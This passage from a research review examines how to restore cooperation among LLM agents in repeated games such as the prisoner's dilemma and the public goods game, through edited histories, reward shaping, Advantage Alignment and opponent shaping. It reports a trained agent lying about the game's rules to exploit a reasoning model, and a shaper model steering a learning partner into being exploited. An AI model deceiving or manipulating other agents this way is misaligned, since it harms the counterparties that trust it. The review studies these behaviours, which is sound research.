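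Cooperation rose in all five models while the number of visible rounds stayed the same, so prompt length alone cannot explain the decline. In a similar test with the traveler's dilemma, the researchers compared purely cooperative invented rounds with invented rounds that mixed mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With two real rounds visible, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after the cooperative history and 3.1% after the mixed one. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated fully after both.

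The last two columns of the table separate the benefit of hiding defections from that of inventing cooperation. For Llama-3.3-70B, hiding all but two rounds raised cooperation by 44 points, and the invented rounds added another 47. For GPT-OSS-20B, the only trained reasoning model in this test, hiding the older rounds raised cooperation by 25 points and the invented rounds added only about 8 more, so most of the gain did not require deceiving the model.

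This is a good way to separate content from length in an experiment, but it has serious problems as a fix for a deployed agent. An agent whose partner had defected in every round would still see 78 rounds of cooperation, so the false record hides a cheater even better than a short record does. If the agent can check its balance, it might also discover the deception by noticing that the balance doesn't match the 780 points it should have earned from 78 rounds at 10 points each. Developers who rely on false records also give models a reason to doubt accurate ones.

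### Removing the chain of thought

The researchers also repeated the games with a prompt that told the models to output only their move. With 80 rounds visible, this raised cooperation in 17 of the 28 combinations, left it unchanged in seven and lowered it in four. The largest gain was in the trust game, where Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rose from 6.9% to 100%. One likely reason is that chains of thought often list past defections, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

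Reasoning can also lower cooperation when the model sees no past rounds. In that condition, Gemma-3-12B cooperated in 99.9% of prisoner's dilemma decisions when it answered directly and 2.7% when it reasoned. The models in Li and Shirado's experiments behaved similarly.

But in the public goods game with 80 rounds visible, Gemma contributed 53.0% of the time with reasoning and never without it. In the traveler's dilemma with 40 rounds visible, Llama-4-Scout's cooperation rate was 95.6% with reasoning and 0.2% without it. Without reasoning, the two copies evidently settled on claiming 4 points instead of 5, so each earned only one point less.

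The two trained reasoning models benefited least. With 80 rounds visible, the instruction not to explain themselves raised GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation by at most 17 points in any game and GPT-OSS-120B's by at most 5. These models reason before answering by default, so the instruction may have hidden or shortened their reasoning without removing it. If it did remove their reasoning, it removed the ability that the intervention was supposed to preserve.

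### Where the decline appears in training

Changing the record does not change how the model reacts to it. That reaction may come from training. In October 2026, some of the same researchers looked for its origin by comparing 21 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026, *COOPSHIFT*). The checkpoints came from seven model lines with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Each line had a base model trained only to predict text, a version after supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate example answers), and a version after further training on preferences or rewards.

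Copies of each checkpoint played 200 rounds, seeing either the last two or the last 40, and the prompt asked for a rationale before each move. Showing 40 rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by 1.2 points in the base models, 8.1 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.9 after the final stage, averaged over six games with two options each. About 70% of the decline beyond that of the base models was already present after supervised fine-tuning, and the further decline of 2.8 points after the final stage was within the margin of error. Of the seven model lines, only InternLM2 had a larger decline in its base model than in either later version.

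However, the base models may not be a good standard of behaviour. The base version of SmolLM2 chose the cooperative option at least 99% of the time in all five games where players have identical roles, whatever the payoffs. But in the traveler's dilemma, where cooperation means making a high claim, it claimed close to the minimum. It may have been picking the same label each time. The effect of training may therefore be partly to make the model pay attention to the game, including the record of past rounds.

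Liu and colleagues followed one line of models, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages of training. When the models could see 40 past rounds, average cooperation in five games was 38.6% after training on human preferences and 53.1% after the next stage, which rewarded following instructions. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, the kind of training that produces reasoning models, then left cooperation nearly unchanged, between 52% and 54%, though this result comes from only one line of models.

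One-shot tests alone would not have shown some of these differences. The versions with preference or reward training contributed 8.6 points more often than the fine-tuned versions they came from in one-shot public goods games, but 0.8 points less often in repeated play with 40 visible rounds.

Liu and colleagues also gave checkpoints identical records but varied what the prompt told them about the future. In one version, the models were told that the current round was the last. In the other, they were told that there was a 99% chance of another round, that their current move would be visible in future rounds, and that the goal was long-run points. Models given the second version held back an average of 15 percentage points more often in a game about a shared resource. In the traveler's dilemma, their claims were 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Contributions to the public goods game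 barely changed, at 73.7% in the final round and 73.2% with more rounds expected, although a player always loses points by contributing in a final round. A statement about the future therefore does not reliably counteract a bad record.

Hiding the record had a clearer effect in the public goods game. When more rounds were likely, fine-tuned models contributed 16 points more with real past records hidden than with them visible, and models from the final stage contributed 22 points more. In *The Memory Curse*, by contrast, most models almost never contributed without a record. The two studies used different models. Many of the saved records also came from games in which cooperation was already low, so seeing them may have discouraged contributions more than seeing no record.

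### Lessons carried over from earlier games

A model's record can also include games it played before the current one. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tested whether a curriculum of practice games could teach cooperation. The four players were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. None was trained as a reasoning model, but the prompts told them to think step by step.

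The full curriculum consisted of a three-round prisoner's dilemma for two players, then a four-player version, then a short public goods game. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 read the results and wrote a lesson of two or three sentences, which the researchers added to the players' later prompts. The researchers then tested the players on a ten-round public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, in which a player could spend one token to take three from another.

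| Preparation | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| Short public goods game only | 199.0 |
| All practice games in random order | 182.0 |
| Full curriculum | 153.6 |
| Full curriculum with neutral lessons | 251.1 |

The lessons explain much of the damage. Backward induction favours defection in a three-round game, and Claude's lesson from the four-player version was that players should defect from round one. The players then applied this advice, which may be sound for three rounds without punishment, to ten rounds with punishment. DeepSeek-V3, for example, cited the earlier lessons when it defected at the start of the final game. When Madmoun and Lahlou kept the practice games but replaced the lessons with generic advice, such as considering the options carefully, payoffs rose above those of players with no practice. Pessimistic reasoning appeared in 62% of the chains of thought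 with Claude's lessons and fewer than 5% with the generic advice.

Punishment must also have reduced earnings, because defection alone could not bring the players' average down to 153.6 tokens. In a group that never contributed or punished, each player would earn 200 tokens over ten rounds, and any contribution would raise the group's total. Some players had concluded from their lessons that immediate punishment sustains cooperation. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 punished a player for contributing 10 tokens when others had given between 12 and 15.

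Madmoun and Lahlou compared the curriculum with a simpler intervention, letting each player broadcast one word before choosing. They tested this in a stag hunt, where four players earn 10 points each if all hunt the stag. If anyone hunts a hare instead, the hare hunters get 3 points each and the stag hunters get nothing. In groups of four different models, the message raised stag hunting from 0% to 96.7%, and the word was usually "stag". But a stag hunt is not a social dilemma. A player who expects everyone else to hunt the stag earns most by joining them, so the message only has to establish what the others will do.

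In the public goods game with punishment, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff by 31%, from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens, slightly worse than the 27% loss from the full curriculum. Players who signalled that they would cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a multiplier of 4, contributions rose from 55% to 100% and payoffs rose slightly. In a group of four, however, that multiplier returns every contributed token to its contributor, so players lose nothing by contributing and the dilemma disappears. The study's only trained reasoning model, o1-preview, was tested only with this multiplier. Madmoun and Lahlou report its results together with those of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose cooperation went from 0% to 100% with messages.

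The curriculum results also point to a risk in replacing a long record with a summary. Claude's lessons stated their conditions, such as a game of only three rounds or a lack of punishment, but players still applied the discouraging conclusions to a game where those conditions did not hold. A summary limited to facts, such as the number of rounds and how often each player cooperated, might avoid this. The experiment did not test this, because the neutral lessons contained no such facts.

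## Reinforcement learning with changed rewards and with reciprocity

A prompt or an edited record works only while it is in the model's context, but further training can change how the model plays without either. In reinforcement learning, the model plays many games, and regular updates make it more likely to repeat moves that received higher rewards than usual. The result depends on what is rewarded and on whom the model plays with during training. Nearly all experiments so far use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most of these models have had no reasoning training.

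### Why training on an agent's own payoff leads to defection

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models on three two-player games of ten rounds each. One is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points and options neutrally labelled A and B.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, depending on its kind, and at least one kind is worth more to one player than to the other. Both players can see all the values. They state at the same time how many of each kind they want, and if their claims for a kind add up to more than ten, they share those items in proportion to the claims. Two players who claim everything each get half of everything.

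The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation and private information. Each player secretly holds rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. The players exchange one message each and then claim coins. If both claim all ten, they get 50 points and 5 points, an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand claims nothing, the other gets 100, so two players who always do this average 50 each over many rounds. Compared with claiming nothing, a player who claims everything with a losing hand gains 5 points and lowers the partner's score by 50.

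Piche and colleagues first trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to play against copies of themselves, rewarding each agent only for its own points. All the models became greedy. In the prisoner's dilemma, their payoffs started above the level for mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before collapsing, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents told the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

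If both players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate with probability p, regardless of what happened before, cooperating earns 3p points on average and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), which is 1 + 4p. Defecting earns 1 + p points more at every value of p, so each update makes defection more likely. Because both players are learning, p falls for both. If it falls from 0.8 to 0, each player's average drops from 2.76 points a round to 1. Each agent's update ignores this joint decline because it treats the partner as fixed.

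Defecting would lose points overall if the other copy reliably retaliated, but an untrained copy may not. Once both copies defect, a single cooperative move only loses points.

Standard training for released models may also make them respond more to private costs, even without rewards from games. In public goods games where models could see 40 past rounds, Liu and colleagues cut each player's return on a contributed unit from 0.8 to 0.4. Contributions fell by about 3 percentage points in base models and about 11 in models with preference or reward training.

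### Paying for a norm or for total welfare

The most direct remedy is to change the reward, which researchers call reward shaping. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) tried this in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* with Gemma 2 2B, a small model that did not reason. The model was prompted not to explain its choice and could produce only two tokens. It played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 points and saw only the previous round. In the main experiments, its partner played tit-for-tat.

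Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards: the model's own points; a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated; the two players' total points, which is equivalent to a welfare weight of 1; and the model's own points combined with the penalty. The table shows how much more reward the model gets in the current round by cooperating instead of defecting. These differences do not depend on the partner's current move.

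| Reward | Partner cooperated last round | Partner defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | −1 | −1 |
| Norm penalty only | +3 | 0 |
| Total points | +2 | +2 |
| Own points and norm penalty | +2 | −1 |

The total-points reward favours unconditional cooperation, and the combined reward favours reciprocity. The penalty alone rules out betraying a cooperator but leaves the model free to cooperate or defect after the other player defects.

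The trained models mostly matched the predictions in the table. The model rewarded with its own points learned to defect. The model trained with the norm penalty almost never defected against a cooperator, and the one rewarded with the total reached mutual cooperation. The model trained with the combined reward cooperated about half the time overall and still avoided defecting against cooperators. Models trained with the total or the combined reward defected slightly more when two models learned at once.

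The selfish result seems odd because a patient selfish player should cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner. The training probably credited each move only with that round's points, so the experiment is a weak test of whether training for long-run self-interest can produce cooperation.

Tennant and colleagues also tested something close to restoring cooperation. They rewarded models for their own points for 500 episodes, then used either the norm penalty or the total points as the reward for another 500. The second phase only partly undid the selfish strategy, but in later tests these models played much like those trained only on the moral reward.

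The researchers tested whether the training generalised by pairing the models with a random partner in the prisoner's dilemma and four other two-player games, with new labels for the options. The norm generalised well. Models trained on it almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the games, and they mostly defected after a defection. Models trained on the total cooperated almost all the time, even in a game where both players do best by choosing the option labelled as defection. They had learned to cooperate because that was the right answer in the training game, but they had not learned to work out which choice maximises the total.

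Some of what the models learned was also tied to particular words. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two training labels, the models' behaviour changed. The models also tended to pick the same labels in unrelated prompts that had no payoffs but mentioned a game or another agent's previous action. A model that reads the payoffs before choosing might avoid this problem, but the researchers did not allow reasoning in this experiment.

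The choice of training game may also matter. *Pedagogical Games*, a later study of moral rewards, reports that training on purely numerical games reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive settings. This happened only with repeated public goods games, not with two-player reciprocity games, and only when the games' difficulty suited the model's ability. If this pattern is general, the two-player prisoner's dilemma is a poor choice for teaching a broad cooperative disposition, even if it is good for teaching reciprocity.

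The two moral rewards also need different information. A trainer can check whether the agent followed the norm by looking at the partner's last move, but must know what the partner earned to reward the total payoff. The partner's earnings are easy to find in a laboratory game and much harder in a negotiation between two companies' agents.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the choice

Rewarding only the final move does not specify how a reasoning model should reach it. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) rewarded both the move and the reasoning. They used 680 moral scenarios on which human annotators had disagreed, each with two possible actions. For each scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote out how a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist would reason and what they would choose. An and Du then trained Qwen-3-4B with one reward for making the choice that fits a given framework and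 another for reasoning in that framework's terms.

On scenarios the model had not seen, its alignment score rose by 0.757 for the utilitarian framework and 0.450 for the deontological one. The score compares the model's fit to each of the three frameworks and converts the results into shares that add up to 1. A setting in the formula determines how much this conversion magnifies small differences, so a gain of 0.757 does not necessarily mean that three quarters of the choices changed.

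An and Du argue that Tennant and colleagues' training and test games were too similar to establish that a moral principle had generalised. An and Du's scenarios are more varied, but they are questions about what to do. The model loses nothing by giving the utilitarian answer, whereas in a social dilemma it would have to give up points. Good moral reasoning about hypothetical questions may not carry over to games, since the models that Abels and colleagues tested were much less generous in games than in simple allocation tasks. The obvious next step is to apply the same double reward to a public goods game, with a reasoning model that starts out free-riding.

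### Agents trained on the total are easy to exploit

Piche and colleagues also tested a reward for the agents' combined points, using Qwen-2.5-7B, which has no reasoning training. In Trust-and-Split, two agents trained this way averaged 49.9 points each, almost the maximum of 50. But when one of them played a greedy agent, trained only on its own points, it averaged 17.5 and the greedy agent 50.6. Two greedy agents get 27.5 each, so the cooperative agent would have done better by becoming greedy too.

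The trained cooperators scored worse against a partner that always grabs than their reward alone would suggest. An agent that claims every coin with a winning hand and none with a losing hand should average 25 points against such a partner. The cooperators averaged less, so they must sometimes have given up coins that were worth more to them than to their partner.

Self-play during training probably contributed to the problem, because the agents never faced a partner that stayed greedy. The reward also contributed, since rewarding the agents' combined total favours unconditional cooperation, just as a high welfare weight in a prompt does. To produce reciprocity, the reward has to depend on how the partner behaves.

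### How Advantage Alignment rewards reciprocity

Piche and colleagues keep each agent's own points as its goal but change how training credits its moves. They use Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues introduced in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2025), before it was used with language models. It is an opponent-shaping method, in which an agent learns to influence how its partner learns. Earlier opponent-shaping methods can require computation that grows with the square of the number of parameters, which is impractical for a language model. Duque and colleagues proved that existing opponent-shaping methods implicitly do the same thing as Advantage Alignment, which is simpler and needs less computation.

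The central quantity is the advantage, which measures how much better a player does from a given round onwards than it does in comparable games. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a move more likely if the player's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces the advantage with a credit that has a second term:

credit(t) = A(t) + β × γ × B(t) × [γ A(t−1) + γ² A(t−2) + …]

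Here t is the current round, A is the agent's own advantage and B is the partner's. The sum in square brackets measures how well the agent has done recently. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so recent rounds count for more than earlier ones. β sets the strength of the second term, and with β = 0 the formula reduces to ordinary training on the agent's own payoff.

The method assumes that the partner chooses a move more often when that move works out well for it. If the partner's last move helped the agent, the agent should therefore try to make the partner better off, so that it repeats the move. If the last move hurt the agent, the agent should try to make the partner worse off.

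Piche and colleagues set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.9 in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, helping the partner might hurt the agent a little, with A(t) = −0.5, and benefit the partner a lot, with B(t) = +2. If only the previous round matters and the agent's advantage in that round was +2, the sum in brackets is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the second term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 1.8 = 1.62. The credit for helping is −0.5 + 1.62 = 1.12, so training makes helping more likely even though it hurt the agent. The table shows how the credit changes with the move and the previous round.

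| Previous round | Current move | A(t) | B(t) | Second term | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good for the agent (+2) | Help | −0.5 | +2 | +1.62 | +1.12 |
| Good for the agent (+2) | Hurt | +0.5 | −2 | −1.62 | −1.12 |
| Bad for the agent (−2) | Help | −0.5 | +2 | −1.62 | −2.12 |
| Bad for the agent (−2) | Hurt | +0.5 | −2 | +1.62 | +2.12 |

Helping gains credit after a good round and loses it after a bad one, as in tit-for-tat. In this example, β must exceed about 0.15 for the second term to outweigh the reward an agent gives up by helping. A very large β is also a problem because agents can raise the second term by doing badly themselves, since two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Piche and colleagues therefore used the smallest β that reliably avoided greedy play, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

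During training, the formula needs the partner's rewards as well as the agent's own, but afterward the agent plays with only the information any player would have.

### Removing luck and keeping old opponents

The formula needs accurate estimates of the advantages. In Trust-and-Split, for example, an agent with a losing hand earns little however well its partner treats it, and it should not learn to punish the partner for that. A common way to estimate advantages for language models is to sample several answers to the same prompt and compare their rewards. In a game of many rounds, this soon takes too much computation, because each game has a different history after the first round and therefore a different prompt.

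Piche and colleagues instead play a group of complete games with the same sequence of random events, such as the same hands in every round. The advantage in one game is its return minus the average return of the others in the group. If an agent earns 300, 340, 260 and 300 points in four games with identical hands, the advantage for the whole 340-point game is 340 − 287 = 53, ignoring the discount. Subtracting the average cancels the effect of bad hands, which all four games share, but not the effect of the agent's own bad play. The formula can therefore still favour punishing a partner for losses the agent caused.

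The researchers also kept a buffer of earlier versions of the agent. The agent played half its training games against a version drawn from this buffer and half against its current self. Without this mix, an agent can become good at playing its latest self but bad at playing anyone else. The training changed only a small set of added weights, so old versions took little storage.

Piche and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to see which mattered. The table shows the average reward per round over three training runs.

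| Training | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the buffer | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the group comparison | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the second term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Without the second term, the agents became greedy in all three games, even though they still played against old versions of themselves. They also became greedy without the buffer in Split No-Comm, and without the group comparison in Trust-and-Split, where private hands and free conversation make rewards noisier. The group comparison changes nothing in the prisoner's dilemma because that game has no random events.

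### Playing cooperators and defectors

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B in eight separate runs per game and tested it against different partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other and with a partner that always cooperated. Against a constant defector, they lost the first round and then defected. They don't seem to have learned to defect at the end, because mutual defection in only the last of the ten rounds would have lowered the average payoff per round to 2.8, and the full method reached 2.96.

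The next table shows points per round in the other two games. The cooperators follow a fixed generous rule in Split No-Comm, and in Trust-and-Split they are agents trained on the total.

| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment against greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
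| Cooperator against greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment against cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents earned 86% of the maximum in Split No-Comm and 83% in Trust-and-Split when they played each other. They lost only a few points against greedy agents, while the cooperators lost heavily. In one game of Trust-and-Split, an agent claimed more after its partner was greedy, then went back to sharing two rounds later, once the partner shared again.

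A prompt could not fully replace the training. Piche and colleagues told the untrained Qwen model to play tit-for-tat and defined cooperation and defection for each game. This produced roughly the right behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma, where the model only has to copy its partner's last move. It did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games, where the model must first judge from claims, values and messages whether the partner cooperated. A stronger model might make this judgement without further training, but the researchers tested the prompts only on the Qwen model.

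### A learner that looks for weaknesses

A fixed greedy partner is a mild test because it does not search for ways to exploit the agent. Piche and colleagues therefore trained a new Qwen agent to earn as much as it could against one unchanging opponent in Trust-and-Split. The first opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a trained reasoning model run at low reasoning effort.

After about 50 training steps, the new agent began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, and the gap between their rewards kept growing. The agent sometimes misstated the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would say that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In an example the researchers examined, it worked through the arithmetic in its chain of thought but did not consider that the other player might be lying. GPT-5 Nano, also at low effort, fell for similar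 deception after about 150 steps, though that experiment was run only once.

Against an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent found no such weakness. It learned to cooperate because cooperation earned it the most against a partner that rewards sharing and punishes greed. This is the best evidence that the trained agents are reciprocal, since the new agent was free to try any strategy.

The comparison was uneven because the Advantage Alignment agent had trained on many games of Trust-and-Split, while GPT-OSS-120B had no special training. More reasoning effort might also have helped GPT-OSS-120B recognize that rock beats scissors. The test still shows that a reasoning model can cooperate too readily and lose to a much smaller model.

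### Where the training failed

Two of the eight training runs in each of Split No-Comm and Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play, which lowered the averages. If the two failed runs in Trust-and-Split earned the greedy payoff of 27.5 points, the other six must have averaged about 46 out of a possible 50. A developer would have to test each trained model and discard the greedy ones.

The failed runs seem to have a technical cause. The software that generated the agents' text and the software that trained them began to assign different probabilities to the same words, which led to bad updates. The agents' language then drifted, and they often failed to follow the required format.

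The method also did not work on another model family. Piche and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had used for Qwen. All three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps, and the model's answers became malformed. They did not adjust the settings for Olmo, so better settings may exist, but all the successful results come from Qwen-2.5.

A third weakness is that the agents exploited unconditional cooperators. In Split No-Comm, the agents earned 134.0 points and the cooperator earned 102.7, although both would have averaged 127.5 if the agents had cooperated fully. The two failed runs explain some of this gap. If those two agents always defected, the other six averaged about 131 points and left the cooperator about 114, so they still exploited the cooperator, but less.

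The exploitation is unsurprising, because the agent's goal is still to earn points for itself. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the developer wants. Exploitation may be part of the job for an agent that haggles for a company, but it is a failure in an agent meant to deal fairly with trusting people. That agent would need an added penalty, like the one Tennant and colleagues used for defecting against cooperators.

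### Steering a partner that is still learning

A model can also use opponent shaping to exploit its opponent. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) paired two copies of Gemma 2 2B. One, the ordinary learner, updated after every 20-round game to increase its own points. The other, the shaper, updated only after every five games and was rewarded for its total over all five, so it could gain by changing what the ordinary learner learned between games. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes. Both models answered with a single token and did not reason.

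In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection, with 1 point each per round. When a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper earned 3.96 points per round and the learner earned 0.10, less than it would have earned by always defecting. The shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply. It held its cooperation steady for a time so that the learner kept cooperating, then slowly reduced it almost to nothing.

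The same method produced mutual gains when the shaper's incentives favoured them. In a two-player stag hunt, pairs of ordinary learners usually hunted hares and averaged 1.30 points. With a shaper, both players hunted stags and earned 3.96. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma that paid the shaper most for mutual cooperation, the learner cooperated too and earned 2.86 points, although its own payoffs still favoured defection.

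Garcia Segura and colleagues also tried rewarding the shaper for the two players' total reward. This shifted the equilibrium, so that the shaper cooperates and the other player defects. A shaper with this reward cannot credibly threaten to stop cooperating, and the agents that Piche and colleagues trained on the total reward had the same weakness.

If a shaper can exploit a learner, two agents that try to shape each other may end up cooperating. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found this with small sequence models rather than language models. Each agent received only its own payoff from 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Half its games were against another learning agent and half against a partner with a randomly chosen fixed strategy. The agents did not know which kind of partner they faced.

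Training with varied partners taught the agents to work out a partner's strategy during the game and adapt to it. This made them vulnerable to extortion, because a partner can steer an adaptable player into cooperating more than its fair share. When Weis and colleagues paired two agents that had learned to extort, each pushed the other into cooperating more. Agents that trained only with other learners, or that knew who their partner was, ended up defecting against each other.

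Past versions of an agent do not provide the same variety. Piche and colleagues trained agents against their own past versions, but without the second term the agents still became greedy, perhaps because those versions were all becoming greedy in the same way. A training pool for language models may therefore need partners with distinct strategies. Nobody has yet shown that such a pool would be enough to make a language model cooperate without a changed reward or Advantage Alignment.

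### Larger models that reason

No published experiment yet shows that reinforcement learning can make a large reasoning model cooperate without weakening its other abilities. Piche and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 Nano only as opponents and did not train them. The broken language in the failed Qwen and Olmo runs suggests that training risks damaging a model's other abilities, at least when it becomes unstable.

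Results from supervised fine-tuning are more encouraging. *You Only Align Once* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to imitate cooperative examples and measured its abilities before and after. The number of mathematics problems it solved, out of 1,319, changed by one. It solved 83 of 164 programming problems both times, although after training it solved 13 that it had previously failed and failed 13 that it had previously solved. Models trained to cooperate through reinforcement learning should be tested the same way, ideally on harder problems and with chain of thought switched on.

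*Avalon-M1* (2026) comes closer to testing a model that reasons at length. It used collective rewards in training and tested a smaller version of the model, Avalon-M1-Mini, at several points during training. In a public goods game, the smaller model's contributions peaked at step 100, collapsed by step 150 and only partly recovered by step 200. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. The collective reward therefore did not teach the model to contribute reliably without the threat of punishment, and a test at step 100 alone would have made the training look much more successful than it was.

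After step 100, the model also chose the stag less and less often in a stag hunt, while its reasoning grew from about 700 to 1,100 words. The share of agents that mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% to at least 96%, but openly self-interested language did not increase. These agents seem to have stopped coordinating because they were wary of their partners, and rewarding the group's success does not remove that wariness.

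## Whether the effects hold in other games and with other counterparts

Most experiments on restoring cooperation used only a few games, and many had a model play copies of itself. Deployed agents will face situations that don't resemble textbook games and deal with models that other companies chose. An intervention is much more useful if its effect holds when the same game is described differently, and with different games and partners.

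### Cooperation that depends on a word

A player who cares only about payoffs should ignore a game's name, story and option labels. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) changed these surface features of the prisoner's dilemma one step at a time. They tested four models without reasoning training. Two copies of the same model played 50 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each gave only its choice. The original prompt named the game, labelled the options Cooperate and Defect, and stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

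| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No statement about the equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Neutral task, no name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral task, rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| The same, with options labelled Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The rescaling turns each payoff x into 2x + 1, which leaves the incentives unchanged. The three larger models cooperated almost every time when the options were labeled Cooperate and Defect. Changing only those labels cut their cooperation to between 36% and 52%.

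Llama-3-8B shifted in the opposite direction, from almost always defecting in the named game to always cooperating in the neutral task with rescaled payoffs, where defecting is just as profitable. It probably defected in the named game because it recognised a game whose textbook answer is to defect.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also estimated which answer Llama-3-8B would give if its processing stopped at a given layer. For the first 24 of its 32 layers, Defect was the more likely answer. The probability of Cooperate then rose to 95% before the final layer reduced it to 39%. They call the late rise a cooperative override. It appeared in every version of the game that used the words Cooperate and Defect, but not when Circle and Square replaced them.

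Adjusting the model's internal activity along one direction also changed its choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, this moved the probability of cooperation anywhere from 0% to 92.5%. But in a stag hunt, pushing in the direction that had raised cooperation made the model more likely to hunt the hare, which is the uncooperative choice.

All the results in the table come from models that answered directly. When the models were asked to reason step by step in the original prisoner's dilemma, most of the cooperation disappeared despite the labels. The reported figures imply average cooperation rates of about 0% for Llama-3-70B, 22% for Qwen2.5-32B and 15% for Qwen2.5-72B, if both copies cooperated equally often. Results for the two Qwen models varied a lot between runs. At least some of the cooperation that reasoning removes may therefore be a response to the wording of the labels, in which case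 it would make little sense to try to restore all of it.

### Games that no model has seen before

The prisoner's dilemma is so widely discussed that training data contain its payoffs, its story and many arguments about how to play it. A model can do well by recalling one of these arguments. To rule that out, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 two-player games with random whole-number payoffs, a neutral description and the labels Circle and Square.

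Six of the games were social dilemmas. In these, the three larger models cooperated in 0% to 39% of rounds, depending on the model and the game, and Qwen2.5-72B never exceeded 1%. Llama-3-8B cooperated in 95% of rounds in one dilemma, 31% in another and at most 2% in the other four.

The lower cooperation does not mean that the models had started to calculate well. Qwen2.5-72B's choices came close to an equilibrium in 42% of the 48 games, Qwen2.5-32B's in 17%, Llama-3-8B's in 8% and Llama-3-70B's in none. When Llama-3-8B always gave its most probable answer, the two copies repeated the same pair of choices from the second round onward in 5 of the 12 games where good play requires mixing the options. One copy kept making the same move even though it lost every remaining round, by as many as 391 points in total.

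A higher cooperation rate in a prisoner's dilemma identified by name is weak evidence that an intervention has changed how a model treats other players. Surface features of the game can also change an intervention's effect. Han and colleagues found that the effect of a cooperative persona reversed at some payoff scales. A tester can first change the labels and story while keeping the incentives the same, then do the reverse. A model that bases its choices on the payoffs should respond only to the second change.

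The same welfare weight can favour cooperation in one game and defection in another, so a different result in a different game isn't always a failure.

Fine-tuning has produced one encouraging result on transfer. In *The Memory Curse*, training Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning from a public goods game also raised cooperation in three games outside the training data, including a prisoner's dilemma with option labels absent from the training examples. However, the model played only copies of itself. It may also have learned a general habit of cooperating, since 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation.

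### Can models tell a dilemma from a harmless game?

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, published in October 2026, compared three older models without reasoning training (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with three newer reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2). The models chose between investing in a green project and a blue one. The payoffs formed either a prisoner's dilemma or a harmony game, where the cooperative choice is also the selfish one. The table shows the model's own points.

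| Model's choice | Partner's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Harmony game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | 5 | 8 |
| Green | Blue | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | Green | 7 | 7 |
| Blue | Blue | 3 | 3 |

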